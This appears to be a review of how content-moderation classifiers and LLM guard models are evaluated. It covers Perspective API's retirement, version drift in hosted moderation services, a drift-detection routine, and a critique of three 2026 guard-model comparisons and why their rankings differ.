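Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective or for higher quotas after February 2026. Existing users can score texts until December 31, after which nobody outside the company will be able to rerun the classifier to check a result. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and its move to other challenges, and it offers no direct help with migration.

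To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 77 public datasets between May 22 and August 28, 2026. They released timestamped scores for 5.9 million texts, but not the texts. The release includes scores for Civil Comments, ToxicChat and HateCheck, so researchers can still compare new classifiers with Perspective on these datasets. Researchers could also compare the 2026 HateCheck scores with Röttger and colleagues' 2020 results to see which errors Jigsaw fixed. The archive can't provide scores for new texts, and its timestamps alone don't show whether the model changed during those three months.

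For the longer term, Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to build and govern their own measurement tools. They propose ten requirements:

| Technical | Governance |
|---|---|
| Citable, fixed versions | Independence from vendors and from the systems it evaluates |
| A stated definition and scope | Open weights, training data and labeling rules |
| Context, such as the speaker and target, as input | Definitions developed with affected communities |
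| Scores that reflect how much people agree | Continuous outside audits with published fixes |
| Separate results for each language | Funding from several institutions |

They call on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group, and on Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines. Meta made a similar handover in 2022, when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons.

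Fixed versions and open weights would solve the problem of silent changes, and they are the easiest of these requirements to meet. Providing context requires more personal data about speakers and their targets, and the researchers neither estimate the cost nor identify lasting funding. Open weights also wouldn't prevent circularity, since anyone could use the classifier to label training data and later use it as a judge. The proposal's ban on this would be hard to enforce.

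### What current services promise

OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies based on category scores may need recalibration. Its *omni-moderation* page lists both a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and omni-moderation-latest, whose underlying model can change. By mentioning only the latter, Hartmann and colleagues make OpenAI's versioning look worse than it is. Testers should request the dated version.

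A provider can still shut down a dated version. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gave six months' notice before shutting down its previous text moderation models in October 2025, including a numbered version and one called "text-moderation-stable".

Language models used as judges have the same problem. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But it lists only three months' notice for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a judge for JailMeter, and Hu tested GPT-4.1 mini as a classifier, so other researchers won't be able to rerun those tests through OpenAI's standard service after the models are retired.

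An update can also change what a classifier looks for. Mistral is replacing mistral-moderation-2411 with mistral-moderation-2603, which has updated categories for dangerous content, criminal content and jailbreaking. Testers then have to redo the label mapping as well as the thresholds. According to Mistral's *Classifiers*, responses include a model name, but the sample request specifies "mistral-moderation-latest". Testers may want to check whether the response gives the dated version or repeats that name.

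### Updating or freezing a service

Products have a strong reason to update their classifiers. In 2020, Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.87 to a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and 0.84 to "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that". By 2023, when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored both texts, the scores had fallen to 0.01 and 0.11. The newer version also caught some swearing that the older one had missed. A platform still using the 2020 version would keep flagging harmless posts like these two.

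OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that 69,000 synthetic training examples, added partly to reduce bias toward demographic groups, raised an earlier model's average AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The 2024 upgrade also improved accuracy across forty languages.

Researchers who compare systems or track changes over time need a fixed version of the classifier. If they score each year's posts with the Perspective model current that year, a retraining can look like a drop in online abuse. But an old classifier may not recognize new slurs and so undercount later abuse. For a long-running study, it is best to score every year's posts with both the old and the new version, and to have people label a sample from each year.

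These needs conflict only when a provider offers a single version. Providers could improve the default model while keeping dated versions available long enough for users to run both on the same texts. That costs money, and no provider will do it forever, so testers still need their own checks.

### A routine for detecting drift

For a one-time comparison, the tester should score all items within a few days and in random order. If they scored English texts on Monday and Arabic texts on Thursday, the effect of a retraining on Wednesday could look like a difference in performance between the languages. For each item, they should store the raw response, the time, the model name they requested and any version string returned.

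They also need a fixed reference set, with harmful and benign items, several languages and some borderline cases. The routine has four steps:

1. Score the reference set twice on the first day to measure ordinary variation between runs.
2. Score it again when the main test ends. If the scores have changed by more than the ordinary variation, repeat the test.
3. Rescore it every month, and whenever a new system joins the comparison.
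4. If the scores change, rescore every earlier system on its stored texts. Mark results as outdated if this is impossible.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend the last two steps for benchmarks like HELM, except for the monthly schedule. Raw scores usually reveal a retraining sooner than flags do, because many scores can shift without crossing the threshold. If a service returns only verdicts and an update changes 1% of them, a random set of 300 items has a 95% chance of including at least one whose verdict changed.

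Measuring the effect takes more items. Suppose the reference set has 2,000 benign texts, and the service flagged 40 of them in January. In February it flags 30 new ones and no longer flags 10 of the old ones, so its FPR rises from 2% to 3%. McNemar's test gives a statistic of (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10, with a p-value of about 0.002. The tester should choose a new threshold on the calibration set, since the old one no longer gives the same operating point.

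An open-weight classifier, saved locally and never updated, can serve as an anchor. If the hosted service and the anchor both start flagging more live traffic, the traffic has probably changed. If only the hosted service flags more and its reference scores have also moved, the service has probably changed. The anchor must stay the same and respond to the same kinds of harm as the hosted service, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate classifier. Detoxify could serve as an anchor for Perspective, although it would be a poor independent check on Perspective's accuracy because it was trained on Jigsaw's data.

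Before a service closes, the tester should run it, its replacement and the anchor on the same human-labeled items. The tester can then see how the two services' errors differ and find the threshold at which the replacement matches the old service's false positive rate.

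## What published comparisons find and why their rankings differ

Three comparisons from 2026 test some of the same guard models and rank them differently. In one, Llama Guard catches more harmful content than ShieldGemma, and in another it catches less. The models have different strengths, and the choice of test items, labels and metric also has a large effect on the rankings.

### Thirteen models on seven benchmarks

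Hu's Safety-Flag (July 2026) uses about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, with roughly 100 harmful and 100 benign items from each. Five of the benchmarks are BeaverTails, XSTest, ToxiGen, WildGuard's dataset and the first version of Aegis. The other two are ToxiChat, which consists of Reddit dialogues and is unrelated to ToxicChat, and Ethics, which is about whether everyday actions are morally wrong and has little to do with content moderation.

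Hu ran six general-purpose open models and four guard models. Hu left three reference models out of the ranking: OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, and a reasoning model derived from Llama-3.1-8B. Hu released every model's verdict on every item, and its confidence where available, but not the items' text.

The benchmarks define harm differently, so Hu converted their labels to "flag" or "do not flag". To check the conversion, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from six benchmarks without seeing the existing labels. Their kappas with the converted labels were 0.89 and 0.87. Agreement was weakest on Aegis (0.68 and 0.61), although the two models agreed well with each other there (0.91). That suggests a problem with some of Aegis's labels, but the sample had only 25 Aegis items. The check left out ToxiGen, the benchmark most relevant to identity mentions.

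The table gives average error rates on six benchmarks. It leaves out Ethics because guard models aren't designed to judge morality. The rates for general-purpose models are derived from Hu's results for each benchmark.

| Model | Type | FPR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 4% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 5% | 35% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 11% | 50% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13% | 11% |
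| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 16% | 23% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 20% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 28% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 40% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 82% | 9% |

Hu concludes that guard models produce fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, since all four guard models are below the general-purpose average of 33%. But that average drops to 23% without Llama-3.1-8B, and two general-purpose models flag fewer benign items than the guard model Aegis.

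WildGuard has the best balance of errors, though its training data overlap with one of the six benchmarks, which gives it an advantage there. Aegis has the same advantage on its own benchmark. ShieldGemma's miss rate is high partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. ShieldGemma misses most of the harms in BeaverTails.

Hu also tested how much confidence scores help human reviewers. When reviewers took over the half of the items a model was least confident about, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%. Gemma's error rate fell from 17% to 8%, while OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%.

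#### Swapping the answer letters

Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate of 85% and OLMo's miss rate of 54%, both over all seven benchmarks, depend heavily on the format of the question. The general-purpose models answered (A) to flag or (B) not to flag. Hu swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Llama's FPR, "flag" as A | Llama's FPR, "flag" as B | OLMo's FPR, "flag" as A | OLMo's FPR, "flag" as B |
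|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 97% | 33% | 9% | 5% |
| Ethics | 100% | 42% | 3% | 73% |
| WildGuard | 68% | 36% | 5% | 31% |

In four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the swap changed which kind of error was more common. All four involved Gemma or OLMo, the two models to which Hu attributes position bias. Llama seems to have it too, because the swap lowered its FPR by 32 to 64 points. Its balanced accuracy on the three benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, the same as OLMo's. Llama may therefore have ranked last largely because of a bias tied to the letter A.

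Hu kept the order fixed in the main comparison, so every model got the same question. But a fixed order doesn't cancel a bias that affects some models more than others. Running both orders and averaging the results would be better.

Safety-Flag does not report results by identity group or dialect. Of its benign ToxiGen statements about groups, OLMo flagged 1%, Gemma 33%, Mistral 61% and Llama 94%. Other researchers could use the released outputs to compare groups, but 100 benign statements would leave only a few for each group.

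### The cheapest classifier

Hu uses a cost formula to show that the best model depends on the product:

cost = (1 − prevalence) × FPR + prevalence × miss cost × miss rate

The result is the average penalty per message, where a false alarm has a penalty of 1 and a miss has a penalty equal to the number of false alarms that would be as bad. For OLMo, if 1% of messages are harmful and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.098 + 0.01 × 1 × 0.541, or 0.102.

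The table uses Hu's FPRs and miss rates on all seven benchmarks: 0.186 and 0.087 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.272 and 0.075 for Gemma, and 0.098 and 0.541 for OLMo. The last two rows add rules that need no classifier.

| Choice | 1% harmful, equal costs | 50% harmful, equal costs | 50% harmful, a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.185 | **0.137** | 0.528 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.270 | 0.174 | **0.511** |
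| OLMo-2-7B | **0.102** | 0.320 | 2.754 |
| Never flag | 0.010 | 0.500 | 5.000 |
| Flag everything | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Hu reports that each of the three models has the lowest weighted error in one column. However, when harmful messages are rare and all errors are weighted equally, OLMo's weighted error is ten times that of never flagging anything. In the last column, Gemma's weighted error is slightly higher than that of flagging everything.

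With these error rates, OLMo is never the best choice if flagging nothing is also an option. When 1% of messages are harmful, flagging nothing is best until a miss is about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and above that Qwen is better than OLMo. Gemma is best only in a narrow range, which is when a miss is about 7 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm if half of the messages are harmful.

Gemma's advantage over Qwen also comes from a 1.2-point difference in miss rate, or about 8 of some 700 harmful items, which could be chance. Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the main ranking because it ran at different numerical precisions on different benchmarks, but it has the lowest cost in most of Hu's cost scenarios. Those scenarios leave out the reference models, including gpt-4.1-mini, which would have a cost of 0.059 at 1% prevalence with equal costs, well below OLMo's.

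### Fourteen guards ranked by recall

Harsh and colleagues ranked 14 open guard models by recall on 79,331 items. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard came first with 83.97%. Some larger models had much lower recall, including Llama Guard 4 (33%) and the 20B gpt-oss-safeguard (25%).

#### Where the benign items came from

About 45% of the items are benign, all from RealToxicityPrompts. The labels are based on Perspective API scores for seven attributes, such as threats or profanity. For each attribute, the researchers averaged the scores of the prompt and its continuation. They labeled the item unsafe if the highest average was above 0.5.

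The guard models received only the prompt. If a prompt scores 0.1 and its continuation 0.95, their average is 0.525, so the item counts as harmful even though the model received only the harmless prompt.

RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of all items, and 56% of its items scored between 0.4 and 0.6. A modest shift in the scores could therefore change more than half of these labels, and Perspective's retraining produced larger shifts. The researchers defend the 0.5 cutoff partly by saying that F1 peaks there, but all five top-ranked models have a higher F1 at 0.4. Qwen3Guard still has the highest recall at every cutoff they tried.

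Many of the benign items are borderline, which makes false positives more likely. Qwen3Guard's overall FPR is 46%. The results at different cutoffs imply that it flagged about 57% of the benign items that Perspective scored between 0.4 and 0.5, and about a quarter of those scored below 0.3. Its FPR on ordinary chatbot prompts would probably be lower than 46%, but a quarter is still very high for text scored as mild.

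#### Is recall the critical metric?

Harsh and colleagues rank models by recall, which they call the critical metric, but a model that flagged every input would come first in that ranking. Qwen3Guard is only fifth by accuracy, behind NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety, Granite Guardian, DynaGuard and WildGuard.

The ranking also depends on one labeling decision. Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025) labels a text safe, controversial or unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as a flag. They also report results with it counted as safe, which would move the model from first place to tenth. The false-positive rates below are derived from their other figures.

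| Guard model | Recall | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" is a flag | 84% | 46% | 70% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77% | 31% | 73% |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 33% | 71% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 69% | 25% | 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" is safe | 47% | 7% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% | 56% |

The two Qwen3Guard rows are the same model at different operating points. Flagging controversial texts catches 37 more of every 100 harmful items but flags 39 more of every 100 benign ones. By Hu's cost formula, this is worthwhile when half of the messages are harmful and a miss is weighted slightly more than a false alarm. If only 1% are harmful, a miss has to be weighted about 100 times as much as a false alarm.

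Some products meet that condition, such as a children's service where people check every flag. But Harsh and colleagues present recall as the right metric for safety applications in general, which their data don't support. More than half of their items are harmful, so the test understates how many false alarms there would be in a product with mostly harmless traffic.

Qwen3Guard ranks first, but its error rates are better evidence of its quality than the ranking is. At a false positive rate of about 7%, it catches 47% of harmful items, compared with 25% for gpt-oss-safeguard. It also has lower false positive and false negative rates than Llama Guard 4.

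#### Missing verdicts

Harsh and colleagues excluded outputs that produced an error and don't say how many there were. The number seems to have been large for GuardReasoner, a guard model that can reason before its verdict. They report a recall of 51% for it, yet count only 39% of all harmful items as missed. Both figures can be right only if about 20% of the harmful items had no usable verdict.

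GuardReasoner's recall would be 41% if a product let those items through and 61% if it blocked them. The model could therefore rank anywhere from 8th to 11th, depending on a rule that is unrelated to its ability to recognize harm.

### A comparison made with NVIDIA

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in June 2026 in partnership with NVIDIA. The comparison covers 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuard's test set and 450 from XSTest. Its main score is the average of the F1 scores on the three datasets.

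Interactive charts show the scores and latencies. The written conclusion is that no single guard model is best, because some catch more harmful content and others allow more safe content. Separate charts show recall and the share of safe prompts allowed, and these two measures are more useful than the average F1.

Equal weights keep ToxicChat from dominating the average, but false alarms lower the three F1 scores by very different amounts. Only 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, while 44% of XSTest's are unsafe. For a classifier with a TPR of 0.80, raising the FPR from 5% to 10% lowers F1 from 0.65 to 0.51 on ToxicChat, but only from 0.86 to 0.83 on XSTest.

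#### Latency

To measure latency, Artificial Analysis sent each model 450 prompts, one at a time, after 20 warm-up requests. Nearly all models ran on NVIDIA's B200-class processors, with the timer on the same machine. The exception, OpenAI's omni-moderation, is available only as a hosted service, so its latency includes internet transit time and isn't directly comparable with the others.

Sending one request at a time measures the delay a single user would notice on an idle machine. Operators of a busy product also need to know how many requests the model can handle at once. The ranking could also change on smaller or older processors.

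#### The partner's interest

NVIDIA had a commercial interest in the result of the Artificial Analysis comparison because it makes four of the guard models tested. The newest dates from June 2, 2026 (NVIDIA, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, 2026), nine days before the comparison appeared. Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently. It also published every prompt it used, which Harsh and colleagues did not do.

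The prompts could have biased the results unintentionally. NVIDIA's models ran with their own templates. IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard need a policy from the user, so Artificial Analysis wrote one for each. A badly worded policy could lower those models' scores without affecting NVIDIA's.

The policies also differ on jailbreak attempts. Granite Guardian's requires flagging them, while gpt-oss-safeguard's doesn't mention them. ToxicChat counts every jailbreak as toxic, and jailbreaks make up roughly a quarter of its toxic prompts. When a jailbreak contains no other harm, gpt-oss-safeguard can follow its policy correctly by not flagging it and still be scored as having missed a toxic prompt.

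### The three designs side by side

| | Hu | Harsh and colleagues | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item balance | About half benign in every benchmark | 45% benign, all from one source | 93% benign in ToxicChat, slightly over half in the others |
| Policy coverage | Each benchmark's own labels; Ethics left out for guards | Eight types of harm; Perspective labeled 85% of items | Each dataset's own labels; testers wrote policies for some models |
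| Training overlap | Marked for WildGuard and Aegis | Not checked | Not stated |
| Thresholds | Each model's own verdict | Mostly each model's own verdict; "controversial" counts as a flag | Each model's own verdict; rule for "controversial" not stated |
| Main metric | Macro-F1, the average of F1 for "flag" and "do not flag" | Recall | Average F1 |
| Slices | By benchmark | By source and type of harm | By dataset |

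None of the three papers compares the classifiers at a common FPR or reports errors by identity group or dialect. Their rankings are therefore weak evidence about which model is fairest or which would catch the most harmful content at a given FPR.

WildGuard 7B is the only guard model that appears in the same size in all three comparisons. Its false positive rate is 13% in Hu's test and 33% in Harsh and colleagues', and its miss rate is 11% in the first and 26% in the second. Since the model is the same, the gap must come from the items, the labels or the way the testers ran it. That gap is larger than the difference between many neighboring models in either ranking.

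### Tracing the reversals

The clearest reversal is between EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, and Llama Guard 4. Harsh and colleagues rank EthicalEye 8th and Llama Guard 12th, but the order depends on the source of the harmful items.

| Source | Share of harmful items | EthicalEye's recall | Llama Guard 4's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 72.8% | 71% | 22% |
| BeaverTails | 26.6% | 31% | 63% |
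| StrongREJECT's requests | 0.4% | 23% | 93% |
| HarmBench | 0.2% | 7% | 92% |
| All harmful items | 100% | 60% | 33% |
| Average of the four sources | | 33% | 68% |

EthicalEye wins overall because nearly three-quarters of the harmful items come from the one source where it does better. If each source counted equally, Llama Guard would have about twice EthicalEye's recall.

The labels explain why the sources differ so much. Perspective labeled RealToxicityPrompts by toxicity, which EthicalEye is also built to detect. EthicalEye catches 92% of the profanity in the test, while Llama Guard, whose hazard categories don't include profanity, catches 12%. Someone who moderates comments might reasonably prefer EthicalEye, but it would be a poor choice for a chatbot that receives dangerous requests.

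The choice of metric explains another apparent disagreement. IBM Research reports scores of 85% and 86% on GuardBench for its four best Granite Guardian models, ahead of NVIDIA's and Meta's models at 76% to 82%. Harsh and colleagues rank Granite Guardian fifth, but it is second by accuracy because it produces fewer false alarms than the four models ranked above it. NVIDIA's Nemotron is still ahead of it by accuracy, but the two comparisons used different data and probably different model versions.

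#### Differences that remain unexplained

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also rank in opposite order in the two tests. Llama Guard catches 65% of harmful items in Hu's test and ShieldGemma catches 50%. In Harsh and colleagues' test, ShieldGemma catches 45% and Llama Guard 33%. The mix of sources in that test explains much of ShieldGemma's lead, because the two are nearly tied when each source counts equally. It doesn't explain Llama Guard's lead in Hu's test. Hu used Llama Guard 3 and the 9B ShieldGemma, while Harsh and colleagues used Llama Guard 4 and the 2B ShieldGemma.

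ShieldGemma's results on BeaverTails are just as hard to compare. The 9B version misses most of the harms in Hu's sample, while the 2B version catches 65% in Harsh and colleagues' test. Harsh and colleagues removed several types of harm that ShieldGemma's policy may not cover, including privacy violations and financial crime. They also tested only prompts, whereas Hu tested prompts together with replies. Either difference could matter more than the model's size, and the published results don't separate these effects.

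The low recall of gpt-oss-safeguard is also hard to explain, because Harsh and colleagues don't publish the policy they gave it. When OpenAI tested the 20B version with its own policies, it slightly outperformed the much larger gpt-5-thinking. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard may be a weak classifier for this kind of text, or the policy may have been too narrow. Running the model on the same items with Artificial Analysis's published policy would help show which.

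Qwen3Guard flagged all 103 of HarmBench's requests but only 84 of StrongREJECT's 154, while WildGuard flagged every request in both sets. Harsh and colleagues suggest a dataset-specific bias, but a parsing error could produce the same pattern. Checking this would require the model's output for each item, which Harsh and colleagues did not release, though Hu's release includes such outputs.
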